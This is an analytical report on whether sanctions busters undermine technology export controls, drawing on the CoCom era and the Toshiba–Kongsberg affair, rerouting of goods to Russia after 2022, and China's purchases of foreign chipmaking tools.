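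| Trait of the third country | Early: major busters, 1950–1990 | Early: trade with US targets, 1950–2000 | Golub: change under US sanctions, 1950–1991 | Golub: change under US sanctions, 1992–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence pact with the sender | more likely | more trade if dependent on the target, less if not | no clear change | more exports to the target |
| Defence pact with the target | more likely | more trade | less trade | no clear change in total, fewer exports |
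| Trade dependence on the target | more likely | more trade | no clear change | no clear change |
| Democracy, if the target is one too | more likely | no clear effect | less trade | less trade |
| Large economy | more likely | more trade | not tested | not tested |

Early and Golub agree that American allies have busted US sanctions in recent decades. They contradict each other about the Cold War, the only period that Early's 2009 study covers, although about a quarter of the cases in the dissertation version of that study had senders other than the United States. Golub's comparison with normal trade is the better test of who changed their behaviour, so I would not rely on Early's Cold War finding about allies. Golub suggests that allies had less reason to follow Washington once the Soviet threat was gone, but he did not test this, and he could not formally compare the two periods because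 he had split the data.

Early's strongest result, the finding about large economies, is harder to judge because Golub used economic size only to predict normal trade and did not test whether it mattered more under sanctions. Golub's objection may also apply here, since large economies trade more with everyone.

Even the result that both studies support does not show that alliances cause sanctions busting. Golub acknowledges that trade may lead countries to form alliances rather than the other way round, and that his models may leave out something that affects both. One such factor could be what a country makes. When American companies leave a market, buyers look for the closest substitutes, and many of these come from industrial allies such as Germany and Japan. Those countries' exports would then rise under US sanctions even if the alliance gave their firms no protection. A sanctioning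 state can still use the pattern to predict where replacements will come from, but it should not infer that ending an alliance would end the trade.

### Does busting make sanctions fail?

Early's *Busted Sanctions* studies the outcomes of 96 cases of US sanctions from 1950 to 2002. According to his Cato Unbound essay, support from even one country that busts the sanctions through trade can make them 30% less likely to succeed that year. It also makes the United States 7% more likely to give up on them.

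The 30% is best read as a relative reduction in the chance of success, which is usually small in any one year. If sanctions had a 5% chance of working each year, a buster would cut that to 3.5%. Over ten years, the chance of their ever working would fall from about 40% to 30%. That is a serious loss for the sender, but most sanctions in this example would have failed even without busting. According to the book's introduction, *Why Busted Sanctions Lead to Broken Sanctions Policies*, almost two-thirds of US sanctions aimed at a political goal have failed.

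South Africa under apartheid shows that a target can still concede when several countries bust the sanctions against it. The United States imposed sanctions in 1985. West German and Japanese trade with South Africa soon rose sharply, and when it later declined, British and Italian trade increased. Early counts all four countries as sanctions busters for at least several years, even though each had imposed limited sanctions of its own. South Africa abandoned apartheid anyway. Early suggests that it might have done so sooner without the trade, which is plausible but can't be determined from the trade figures.

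Elena McLean and Taehee Whang found less effect. In their study, sanctions worked more often when the target's main existing trade partners cut back their trade, but the arrival of new leading partners made no difference. Early objects that they used one fixed measure for a whole episode, although busting varies from year to year. His yearly measure is an improvement, but a target whose economy is growing will both attract more trade and find it easier to resist sanctions, so some of the 30% may reflect the target's own strength rather than the help it received.

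Early's results on political support have also varied with how he measured it. PoliSciData's *Why Black Knights Only Break Sanctions When Traders Join In* summarises a 2011 study of 96 US sanctions episodes, which found that black knights did not make sanctions fail by themselves and had a strong effect only when commercial busters were helping the same target.

For the book, he instead measured how much official development aid the target received from all donors. An increase of around $230 million in a year made sanctions about 9% less likely to succeed and 41% more likely to fail, meaning that the United States lifted them without getting what it wanted. A similar fall in aid made success 9% more likely and failure 30% less likely, according to the same Cato Unbound essay. But the measure counts aid given for any reason, so it shows how much money from abroad helps the target rather than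 the effect of deliberate attempts to defeat sanctions.

### The sanctions that never happened

All these estimates come from sanctions that governments chose to impose. In the working paper *Opening New Doors*, Wei uses a game-theoretic model to argue that a government may not impose sanctions if it expects a rival to bust them. After the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, for example, the Trump administration declined to sanction Saudi Arabia, partly because it worried about pushing the country towards Russia, which could have supplied arms instead.

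In *Sanctions and Alternate Markets*, Peksen and Peterson (2016) found evidence from 1950 to 2005 that the US was more likely to sanction countries with economically weak allies. They used the combined economic strength of a target's allies to measure the other markets open to it. In their summary for LSE, *The US is more likely to impose sanctions on countries that have poor allies*, they add that strong outside support does not always deter Washington, as the long embargo on Cuba shows.

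This could explain part of Golub's finding that the target's allies do not come to its aid. If the United States tends to avoid sanctioning countries whose allies are rich and willing to help, the data will mostly contain countries whose allies could do little for them. Black knights would then look rarer and weaker than they are. The 30% estimate has the same problem, since it leaves out sanctions that were never imposed because of potential busters.

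### What total trade can't show

Golub's data end in 2006, and Early's main studies end earlier. Some more recent work addresses different questions. *The geometry of inconvenience and perverse equilibria in trade networks*, for instance, uses a theoretical model to suggest that more trade among the busters could limit their profits as middlemen, but it does not test who the busters are.

A more basic problem with applying these findings to technology denial is that both authors measured total trade. Suppose a target trades $1 trillion a year with the world and buys $5 billion of essential machines, or 0.5% of that trade, from a single foreign company. If the company's home country sells the target little else, it falls far short of the 5% that Early requires of a buster, even though it may have defeated the control on its own. A country that sold the target $60 billion of cars and food would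 pass that threshold without supplying any of the machines. Early warns that when sanctions cover specialised goods such as advanced technology or oil, the size of a country's economy may be a poor guide to its ability to help the target.

The studies also treat very different sanctions alike. Golub's main model counts both a cut in finance and a complete trade embargo as sanctions, although his main findings held when he allowed for the most comprehensive ones. The closest category to technology denial in Early's data is sanctions meant to weaken a target's military capacity, including the Western controls on strategic exports to the Soviet Union. In his Cold War study, the odds that a country became a major buster were about 1.5 times as high for these sanctions as for those with other aims. But in his analysis of US sanctions up to 2000, the same motive made no clear difference to trade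 with the target. Neither result shows whether the target obtained the goods the sender was trying to withhold.

Golub's export result applies best to technology denial, because technology denial concerns what the target can buy. Given that result, a sender that stops selling to the target has good reason to expect its own allies to sell more to it, though not necessarily the goods the sender wants to deny.

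## What happened when earlier technology embargoes met outside suppliers?

Two embargoes have left many records of individual sales, which can show which goods the target obtained. From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. Since 2022 much the same group of countries has restricted sales of chips, machinery and many other goods to Russia.

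### How CoCom worked

The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated the Cold War embargo through a committee in Paris, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). No treaty bound them. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes CoCom as a gentlemen's agreement, meaning that its members made political promises with no legal force.

CoCom kept secret lists of nuclear goods, weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Every member had to agree before the committee restricted an item, and each government then enforced the restriction with its own laws, customs and police. A member could ask for an exception to sell a listed item to the Soviet Union, which also needed everyone's consent, though governments could decide for themselves on exceptions for the less sensitive half of the dual-use list. CoCom could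 not punish a member that sold without asking. It had about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year.

The United States had less trade to lose than its Western European allies. In the early 1980s, the Eastern bloc accounted for 1.7% of American exports but 2–6% of the total trade of the larger Western European countries. Washington usually wanted to restrict more goods than its partners did, and it kept its own, longer list of 214 categories, of which only 124 matched CoCom's.

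*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes how Washington tried to impose its stricter view in the early 1980s by extending its sanctions on the Soviet Union to European companies that were supplying a Soviet pipeline project. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and a close ally, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their companies to ignore the American sanctions and fulfil their contracts.

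The United States itself also weakened the embargo. When relations with Moscow improved in the 1970s, CoCom's exceptions grew to thousands a year, and American requests for them encouraged other members to request more. The Nixon administration let the American company Bryant Grinder sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped them build more accurate missiles.

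Sweden, Austria and Switzerland stayed outside CoCom. They made some of the listed goods themselves, and Soviet buyers could route other countries' goods through them. Trade with the East made up 10–25% of total trade for some neutral countries, so they had more to lose from restricting it than most members did. One safeguard was the import certificate, in which the buyer's government confirmed that goods would arrive and that nobody would re-export them without its approval. In 1985 Congress offered countries outside CoCom the same treatment as members when buying controlled American goods, provided they adopted comparable controls. This gave a Swedish manufacturer that relied on American components a reason to want its government to cooperate.

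### Foreign availability

American export law also recognised a principle called foreign availability, which holds that a control no longer serves its purpose once the target can buy an equivalent product from another country. Exporters could invoke it when they applied for a licence, but the foreign product had to be comparable in quality and available in sufficient quantity. If a Soviet factory needed 50 metal presses and the only foreign maker of equivalent presses could build five a year, the American control would still delay the factory by years.

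Foreign availability was hard to prove because sellers had reason to keep quiet. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American manufacturer, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused because the presses could help the Soviet aircraft industry, then changed its mind because France was already supplying similar ones. The US government asked CoCom for an exception, but CoCom refused because France, which had not consulted the committee about its sales, had never admitted to them. The Soviets got their presses from France, and Cyril Bath lost the order.

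One sale that breaches an embargo can lead to others, because it gives the next seller an excuse. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, had turned down Soviet requests for advanced milling machines. According to Lind and Mastanduno, it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment in breach of CoCom's rules. France later defended those sales partly by saying that CoCom "did not work very well".

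### The Toshiba–Kongsberg affair

A submarine's propeller makes noise when its blades create bubbles and when they cut through the hull's wake. Around 1980 the Soviet Union learned from John Walker, an American who sold it US Navy secrets, that the Americans were tracking its submarines by this noise. The Soviets then looked for machines that could cut smoother propellers.

A milling machine cuts metal to shape. Each of its axes is a direction in which it can move or turn the cutter or the workpiece, and the machine must control several axes at once to follow the curved surface of a propeller blade. CoCom prohibited the sale of machines with more than two axes to the Soviet bloc, and Toshiba Machine made one with nine.

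Tekmashimport, a Soviet trading organisation with links to the KGB, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow, and Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine. C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, handled the export. The trading arm of Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computer controls. In 1981 the parties signed contracts worth $17.4 million for four nine-axis machines. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), each machine stood two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across.

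Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its controls were for less capable machines. By December 1983 two of the machines were in a Leningrad shipyard, and the others followed. Toshiba Machine also sold the Soviets four five-axis machines, disguised as drilling machines, for $10.7 million, and all four were running by late 1984.

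The Soviets needed the sellers' help long after they had paid. The contracts included five years of service and spare parts. Over eighteen months, Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to the Soviet Union to install the nine-axis machines, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check them. The false documents were enough to get the machines exported, and Wrubel notes that nobody shipped them through a third country to hide the destination.

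Accounts of the discovery differ. Japanese officials said that Wako Koeki's Moscow manager demanded money for his silence in December 1985, did not get it and wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from a series of clues. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a declassified article from the CIA's in-house journal, records that Japan rejected the American allegations three times before admitting the violation in mid-1987. Toshiba Corporation owned 50.8% of Toshiba Machine. According to The Christian Science Monitor, an American law firm that investigated for the parent company found that Toshiba Machine's top management had authorised the sales. The firm's report also described burned records and silenced whistle-blowers, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*.

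Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million, and stopped C. Itoh's machine-tool exports to them for three months. Toshiba Corporation's chairman and president resigned. The criminal penalties were much lighter. In March 1988 the Tokyo District Court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives, but only for parts and software they had supplied after the machines were sold, because the three-year limit for prosecuting the sale itself had passed. The company was fined about $15,700, less than 0.1% of the price of the first four machines, and both executives received suspended sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

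Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged three Kongsberg officials. In Washington, members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers, and a 1988 trade law imposed sanctions. The presidential order reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries* banned imports from Toshiba Machine and the Kongsberg trading company for three years and barred federal agencies from buying from either firm or its parent.

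The Norwegian police then found that the affair was part of a larger trade. Over ten years, French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Of the other countries involved, only West Germany had cooperated with the investigation.

### The dispute over the damage

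One Pentagon official estimated that the sale had advanced Soviet propellers by seven to ten years, and that the United States would have to spend $25–30 billion on submarine detection to make up for it. A senator told Congress that the distance at which NATO could hear Soviet submarines had fallen from 200 miles to 10. King's College London found published damage estimates ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody could measure the damage reliably.

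Only two of the nine-axis machines were in place by the end of 1983, and American officials contradicted each other about whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after that. Officials first blamed the nine-axis machines, but later believed that the Soviets used the five-axis ones for submarines and the larger ones for aircraft carriers. Toshiba argued that the Soviets already had French equipment of the same kind, as the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reported.

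Both sides had an interest in how much damage the sale was thought to have done. Japan and Toshiba wanted to limit the punishment, and *The Toshiba Case* says that many in the Defense Department leaked the CIA's findings to argue for sharp increases in submarine spending. The machines probably helped the Soviets, who went to great trouble to get them. But the highest damage estimates assume that the submarines would have stayed noisy without this sale, and the French sales make that doubtful.

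The effect of CoCom as a whole is just as uncertain. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet theft and smuggling had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The two estimates conflict on the size of the lead in the 1970s, but both rest on the assumption that controls could only delay Soviet progress.

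The Soviets had more trouble using foreign technology than getting it. By the time their engineers had copied a Western production line, the West had newer technology. Managers at one chemical plant made British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve, adding that the worker should use both hands and turn it three times counterclockwise. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet economic system held the country back more than CoCom did, and they warn that Chinese firms absorb foreign technology far better.

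### Goods bound for Russia after 2022

Most advanced economies imposed export controls on Russia within weeks of its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. China did not join them, and neither did Turkey, despite being a NATO member. By the end of the year, the European Union's restrictions covered all or part of 2,182 product categories, from semiconductors to ski suits.

Exports to Russia's neighbours soon jumped. Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* argues that the increase was far too large to reflect local demand, but calls the evidence circumstantial. Exports to Kazakhstan might also have grown because its economy was doing well, or because the whole world was buying more of the same products. In *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024) used a method that rules out both explanations.

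Their method, triple differencing, compares exports before and after the sanctions, exports of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods, and exports to Russia's neighbours and to the rest of the world. Suppose European exports of sanctioned goods to Kazakhstan rise from $100 million to $240 million, while exports of other goods rise from $100 million to $180 million. A boom in Kazakhstan should lift both, so it would not explain why the growth factor for sanctioned goods is a third higher (2.4 ÷ 1.8 = 1.33). If that factor is also 5% higher for sanctioned goods in the rest of the world, worldwide demand accounts for that much, leaving 27% unexplained (1.33 ÷ 1.05 = 1.27).

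Chupilkin and colleagues compared monthly exports of sanctioned and other goods from the EU and Britain between 2017 and 2023. They focused on Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which belong to a customs union with Russia and can send goods there with few checks. Exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose 20–45% more than exports of other goods. Both types of exports had followed similar trends before the war. The new routes took two to four months to set up.

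Many of the goods never reached the three countries. A truck bound for Kyrgyzstan can unload in Russia on the way. The economists compared the exports that European countries reported with the imports that the destinations recorded. In one category of vehicle parts, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan used to record imports worth 89–110% of the reported exports, but in 2022 they recorded only 30%. Across all goods, more than $2 billion a year in reported exports did not appear in the destinations' import records, about half of the unusual increase in exports to the three countries. Early suspected that trade through a target's neighbours escapes official statistics, and this comparison can detect some of it.

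Rerouting through the three countries nevertheless offset less than 10% of the sanctions' impact on Russia, according to *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025), a later version of the study. The share varied widely between products. In more than 450 categories, the increase in exports to the neighbours was over half as large as the fall in direct exports to Russia. The figure was around 60% for printers and well over 100% for laptops.

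The 10% estimate covers only one route. Direct exports from China and Turkey to Russia rose above their pre-war trends from mid-2022, especially in sanctioned goods, and replaced more Western supplies than the neighbours did. The study groups the United Arab Emirates and Hong Kong with the rest of the world, so its estimate of rerouting leaves out goods that reached Russia through Dubai, as American computers once reached Iran.

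Russia depended on China even more for chips. Over 80% of the chips it bought after the invasion came directly from China, according to a 2024 report by Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry (summarised in Export Compliance Daily's *US, Allies Should Crack Down on Chinese Chip Suppliers to Russia*). His Russian customs data ends in July 2023. Some of the chips were Western brands that had passed through several distributors. Miller found no evidence that Chinese factories were secretly making chips for Russian customers. Most of the trade went through normal commercial channels. It usually broke American law, but the Chinese government tolerated it.

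Governments made some routes harder to use, but new ones kept opening. After the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023, fewer of them went missing than expected from the trend in other goods. In 2025, exports to Russia from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan increased for some high-priority goods, a group that includes electronic components and machine tools, according to a report covered in bne IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting*.

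The governments of small transit countries had little reason to stop the trade. In Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, the extra exports from advanced economies alone were worth 8–11% of GDP in 2022.

Russia paid more for the goods it imported. The average price of EU goods exported directly to Russia rose by 11% more than expected, and Turkish prices by about 20%. China's prices for dual-use and industrial goods rose 10–15% more than its prices for other goods. The prices Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan charged Russia rose the most, by around 70%, though some of this increase may reflect a shift towards more expensive models. Miller found that Russia paid almost double for some chips.

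A government at war can usually afford higher chip prices. If a missile contains $2,000 worth of chips and their price doubles, the missile costs only $2,000 more.

### Which goods got through

| Goods and target | Size | Possible sellers | Servicing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chips, Russia | hundreds fit in a suitcase | many makers and distributors | none | Russia kept buying, at higher prices |
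| Laptops and printers, Russia | a small box | many makers and shops | little | rerouted exports replaced more than half of lost EU and British sales |
| Used American etching tools, Russia | a large machine | second-hand dealers | regular, but without the maker's help | at least three reached Russia |
| Propeller milling machines, Soviet Union | over 220 tonnes | several Japanese and European firms | five-year contract | makers sold and serviced them |
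| EUV lithography machines, China | about 180 tonnes | one maker | constant | no confirmed delivery |

Small, standard goods were the hardest to stop. Smugglers have carried banned AI chips into China in small shipments. Controls on such goods can raise their price and interrupt supply for a few months, but they have seldom kept the goods out for long.

A machine's large size didn't always prevent its illegal export. Toshiba's nine-axis machine weighed more than an EUV lithography machine, but it left Japan with an export licence because its maker lied about what it was. Customs officers who can't tell a nine-axis machine from a two-axis one will let it through, however large it is.

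The number of possible sellers mattered more. If each maker independently had a 10% chance of selling to the target, a control would fail 10% of the time with one maker, 41% with five, and 65% with ten. In practice makers watch each other, as Toshiba watched the French, so the first sale makes the next more likely.

A complex machine that needs installation, parts and repairs is hard to use without its maker's help. The Soviets had that help, but Russia often did not. Lam Research made the three etching tools in the table and sold them years before a company registered in Hong Kong bought them second-hand and had them shipped to Russia from South Korea and Taiwan. Lam had no part in that deal. Such purchases can keep an old production line going, but they depend on what other factories are discarding. Where a toolmaker was willing to sell directly, Russia could get much more at once. In February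 2023, South Korea's Jusung Engineering sent $29 million worth of chipmaking equipment to a Russian company that the United States sanctioned only later.

The records omit sales that nobody discovered, so they probably understate how much reached both countries. But the known cases suggest that controls on large, complex machines failed mainly when a maker decided to sell and its own government did not look closely. In 1987 Norway had six officials overseeing export licences, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488.

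## Why does China buy so many foreign chipmaking tools, and will it continue?

The more a toolmaker can earn in China, the more tempted it is to sell there, and China is the industry's largest customer. Chinese factories spent $38 billion with the five leading toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. This spending made up 39% of the five companies' worldwide revenue, up from about 25% two years earlier. State-owned firms accounted for 69% of the $38 billion.

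The $38 billion includes servicing but excludes smaller toolmakers. SEAJ (2026), the association of Japanese toolmakers, helps compile a broader count from the monthly sales of more than 95 equipment companies.

| Purchases of chipmaking equipment | 2024 | 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | $49.6 billion | $49.3 billion | $11.0 billion |
| Rest of the world | $67.6 billion | $85.8 billion | $25.6 billion |
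| China's share | 42% | 37% | 30% |

China bought about as many chipmaking tools by value in 2025 as in 2024, while the rest of the world bought 27% more. Taiwan, which was adding factories for AI chips, accounted for most of that increase. ASML also expects China's share of its revenue to fall, from 36% in 2024 to about 20% in 2026, according to Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. When total sales are growing, China's share can fall even if its spending doesn't. In July 2026 SEMI, the industry's international association, forecast that China would remain the largest buyer through 2028, with slower growth in 2026.

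### What the orders are for

SEMI (2026) attributes China's 2025 spending to factories for older chips and "select advanced capacity", but doesn't say how much went to each. Most of the money probably went to older chips. The Select Committee found that China was steadily gaining market share in them, while its share of the world's capacity for advanced logic chips stayed small. Even a full list of purchases would not show how the spending was divided, because many etching and deposition tools can be used in either kind of factory.

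Demand for advanced production has grown with AI, especially in memory chips. CXMT, China's leading maker of the working memory used in computers and AI servers, took in $17.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, seven times as much as a year earlier. Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, reports that CXMT's chief executive credited higher output and a worldwide memory shortage that had pushed up prices. That quarter's revenue was more than a third of what China spent on chipmaking equipment in 2025. A company with such sales can pay for tools without much state help, at least until the shortage ends.

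Many other buyers depend on the state. The government's main chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, has raised about $100 billion in three rounds since 2014. The Select Committee cites an estimate of another $73 billion in direct state funding between 2014 and 2021.

A subsidy can let a foreign seller charge more. Suppose a machine will earn a private chipmaker $35 million over its life, so the firm would pay no more than that. If the government adds a $10 million grant because it wants the factory built, the firm can pay up to $45 million, and a seller without competitors can take much of the extra $10 million.

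State-backed buyers still care about price, though. Naura, one of China's largest toolmakers, reported that its gross margin fell from 41.4% to 39.4% in the first nine months of 2026, partly because it had given bulk buyers better terms to win market share (张, 2026, *半导体设备企业三季报*).

### Buying ahead of the next control

Some of the tools China buys go into storage. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* found that as the controls tightened, the leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers' sales to China kept growing faster than their sales elsewhere. Its most likely explanation is that Chinese factories bought early because they expected Washington to tighten the rules again. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought and would probably soon order less. A month later,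 a Lam executive described similar stocking.

After the Dutch government restricted three of ASML's newer immersion machines in late 2023, Chinese orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled in a year. Some buyers needed a replacement for the newer models, but they may also have ordered the 1980i because they could see that Washington might restrict it next.

Stockpiling makes sales figures hard to interpret. Suppose China's factories install 100 etching machines a year. Fearing a ban, they buy 150 a year for two years and store the extra 100. If no ban comes, they can then buy 50 a year for two years before returning to 100. Sales in the second year would overstate demand by half. Someone looking at sales in the fourth would conclude that Chinese rivals had taken half the market, although the factories had installed 100 foreign machines every year. If a ban comes in the third year, the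 factories can install the stored machines for another year, so the ban will seem to have failed.

In July 2025 SEMI expected Chinese purchases of chipmaking tools to fall from their 2024 record, but they stayed level. New demand for AI chips may have replaced the orders that stockpiling had brought forward. Chinese factories may instead have kept stockpiling because they still feared new controls, and the MATCH Act now gives them another reason to do so. The totals fit both explanations. If AI demand explains the 2025 figure, orders could hold up for years, but if stockpiling does, they should fall once factories have stored enough tools.

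Quarterly figures are even less reliable. China bought $10.3 billion of equipment in the first quarter of 2025 and $13.1 billion in the last, according to SEAJ (2026). TelecomLead's *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Surge 24% in Q2 2025 to $33.07 bn* gives $11.4 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $14.6 billion of the year's total for the third. Purchases therefore rose by over 40% between the first and third quarters, even though the total for the year did not grow.

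### Did export controls cause the drive for self-sufficiency?

Critics say the controls pushed China into making its own tools. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, used this argument against the MATCH Act in October 2026, saying the act would speed up Chinese development of competing technology.

China's plans are older than the controls. CSIS dates the modern era of American chip controls to April 2018, when Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. The Chinese government had called for self-sufficiency in chip technology as early as 2006, and in 2015 it published a roadmap with deadlines for toolmakers:

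| Target in the 2015 roadmap | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Chinese firms supply half of the tools for 90–32 nm chips | before 2020 |
| Chinese firms supply half of the 90 nm lithography machines | before 2020 |
| Chinese firms supply 30% of the tools for 20–14 nm chips | before 2025 |
| China makes immersion DUV machines | before 2025 |
| China makes EUV machines | before 2030 |

China has missed its lithography deadlines so far, although the immersion machines that went into production in Shanghai in 2026 may prove only a year or two late.

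The Big Fund also invested early, backing AMEC, a maker of etching tools, in 2015. CSIS found that research spending at China's eight largest listed toolmakers had grown very rapidly since that year. Growth slowed somewhat after 2021, just as the controls became much stricter. If the controls had caused the boom, growth should have sped up. CSIS cautions that stockpiled foreign tools may have held back Chinese toolmakers' sales for a time, and that the figures leave out Huawei, which has toolmaking subsidiaries.

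The ZTE case frightened Chinese companies. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full-time to remove American technology from its supply chain, though no major American control yet applied to YMTC. CSIS accepts that such fears made China want its own tools more, but points out that wanting them doesn't mean China can make them. From 2022 the controls also cut Chinese toolmakers off from American components and expert help they had been using. China came to dominate equipment for making solar cells, which is similar to chipmaking tools but simpler, without any American controls to provoke it.

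CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the controls more weight. It argues that they almost certainly raised demand for Chinese tools, because factories cut off from foreign tools have more reason to buy Chinese ones and help develop them. Toolmakers need this help because a new tool has to be tested on a real production line. Testing and approval at the customer's factory usually take 3 to 24 months, according to 张, and a factory that can buy a proven American tool has little reason to go through that for an untested one.

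Chinese firms' share of world sales of polishing tools, which flatten the wafer between layers, rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, right after Washington imposed broad controls in October 2022. The timing fits CSET's argument, but part of the rise may be due to China buying a larger share of the world's tools. Chinese toolmakers sell mostly at home, so their world share grows when China's purchases do. If they supply 10% of Chinese purchases, and China goes from 25% to 40% of the world market, their world share rises from 2.5% to 4% even if they win no customers from foreign rivals.

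The controls therefore did not cause the drive for self-sufficiency, but they probably sped it up by giving Chinese toolmakers customers who had previously preferred foreign machines. The effect was probably largest for tools that China was already close to making. Further restrictions may speed up the drive less than Dassen suggests, because both CSIS and the Select Committee think Chinese toolmakers were already receiving about as much money as they could use.

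### What Chinese toolmakers can supply

CSET's figures for Chinese firms' share of world sales vary a lot between types of tool:

| Type of tool | Chinese share, 2024 | Change since 2019, in percentage points | Largest supplier, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing simple finished chips | 69% | +24 | China |
| Stripping off the light-sensitive coating | 35% | +17 | China and Japan |
| Dry etching (with gas rather than liquid) | 11% | +9 | United States, 59% |
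| Deposition, all types | 7% | +6 | United States, 61% |
| Atomic layer deposition (the most precise type) | under 1% | none | not given |
| Lithography | very small | almost none | Netherlands, 79% |

Chinese toolmakers hold some of their largest market shares in small markets. The world spent about $300 million on stripping tools in 2024, compared with $18.5 billion on dry etching tools. The leading Chinese-owned supplier of stripping tools is a US-based company that a Beijing investor bought in 2016. Neither measurement tools nor lithography tools are among the six broad types in which CSET found Chinese gains.

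CSET's data stop in 2024, and Chinese toolmakers have sold much more at home since then. Estimates of their share of the equipment that factories in China bought in 2023 range from 9.6% to 15%. By September 2026 their share was about 23% by value, according to figures from a Chinese research firm reported in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026). They made 35% of the tools installed in Chinese factories, so their machines are probably cheaper on average than foreign ones. The article attributes the growth to American controls and a worldwide shortage of equipment, which has sent some Chinese buyers to domestic suppliers.

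It is hard to tell whether factories choose Chinese tools or are told to buy them. The 2015 targets set the share Chinese toolmakers should reach, but did not oblige any particular factory to buy from them. An analyst at SEMI, quoted by 张, says that Chinese factories are deliberately raising the share of equipment they buy at home. Since the state owns most of the large buyers, officials can steer their purchases without publishing a rule, and outsiders would see only the rising share.

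Chinese toolmakers now have more orders than they can quickly fill. Li (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*, reports that component shortages could delay deliveries. ACM Research's Shanghai company, which makes cleaning tools, had orders worth about $2.6 billion in September 2026, up 88% from a year earlier. AMEC had a similar value of orders, with deliveries scheduled into the first half of 2027. Naura's third-quarter revenue rose only 1.3% from a year earlier, but the company blamed tight supplies of some materials for pressure on deliveries, so its sales may understate demand for its tools.

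ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that the company's Chinese rivals had made little progress, lacked drive and posed no competitive threat, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). His view is consistent with Dassen's warning, made the same week, if Chinese lithography firms lack drive because their customers can still buy from ASML. But the company also had an interest in both statements, because investors want to hear that its market is safe and legislators may drop a ban that they think would backfire.

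### How a shrinking market changes the seller's choice

Foreign toolmakers' sales in China can fall even if China keeps spending. If total purchases stayed at $50 billion a year and Chinese toolmakers' share rose from 23% to 50%, foreign firms' sales would fall from $38.5 billion a year to $25 billion. A foreign toolmaker that expects this has less reason to fight a ban on sales to China. For a firm earning $500 million a year there, a ban would cost $5 billion if it could otherwise keep selling for ten years, but only $1.5 billion if Chinese rivals would replace it in three.

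The same expectation gives the toolmaker more reason to sell while it can. Normally it might refuse to sell a machine that a customer could learn from. If the sale earns $100 million now but helps a rival take $200 million of later profits, the company does better to refuse. But if it expects the rival to take those profits anyway, it gains nothing by refusing.

Companies that sell chipmaking tools to China have reason to worry about being replaced by Chinese suppliers. The chipmakers SwaySure and PST were among the top customers of all five leading toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. Both belong to a Shenzhen state investor that also owns SiCarrier, a company trying to replace those same toolmakers. A foreign firm facing this risk may well sell as much as possible this year and resist a ban less next year.

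Strong demand elsewhere also makes the Chinese market easier to give up. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that if China were shut out, chipmakers would build the factories somewhere else, and "it doesn't change the 2030 picture that much". His argument is stronger now that demand has grown. World equipment sales reached $48.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026), and ASML has begun discussing orders for 2030. A toolmaker with a full order book can sell other customers many of the machines that China would have bought, though a new factory in Taiwan may not need the older lithography models that China buys.

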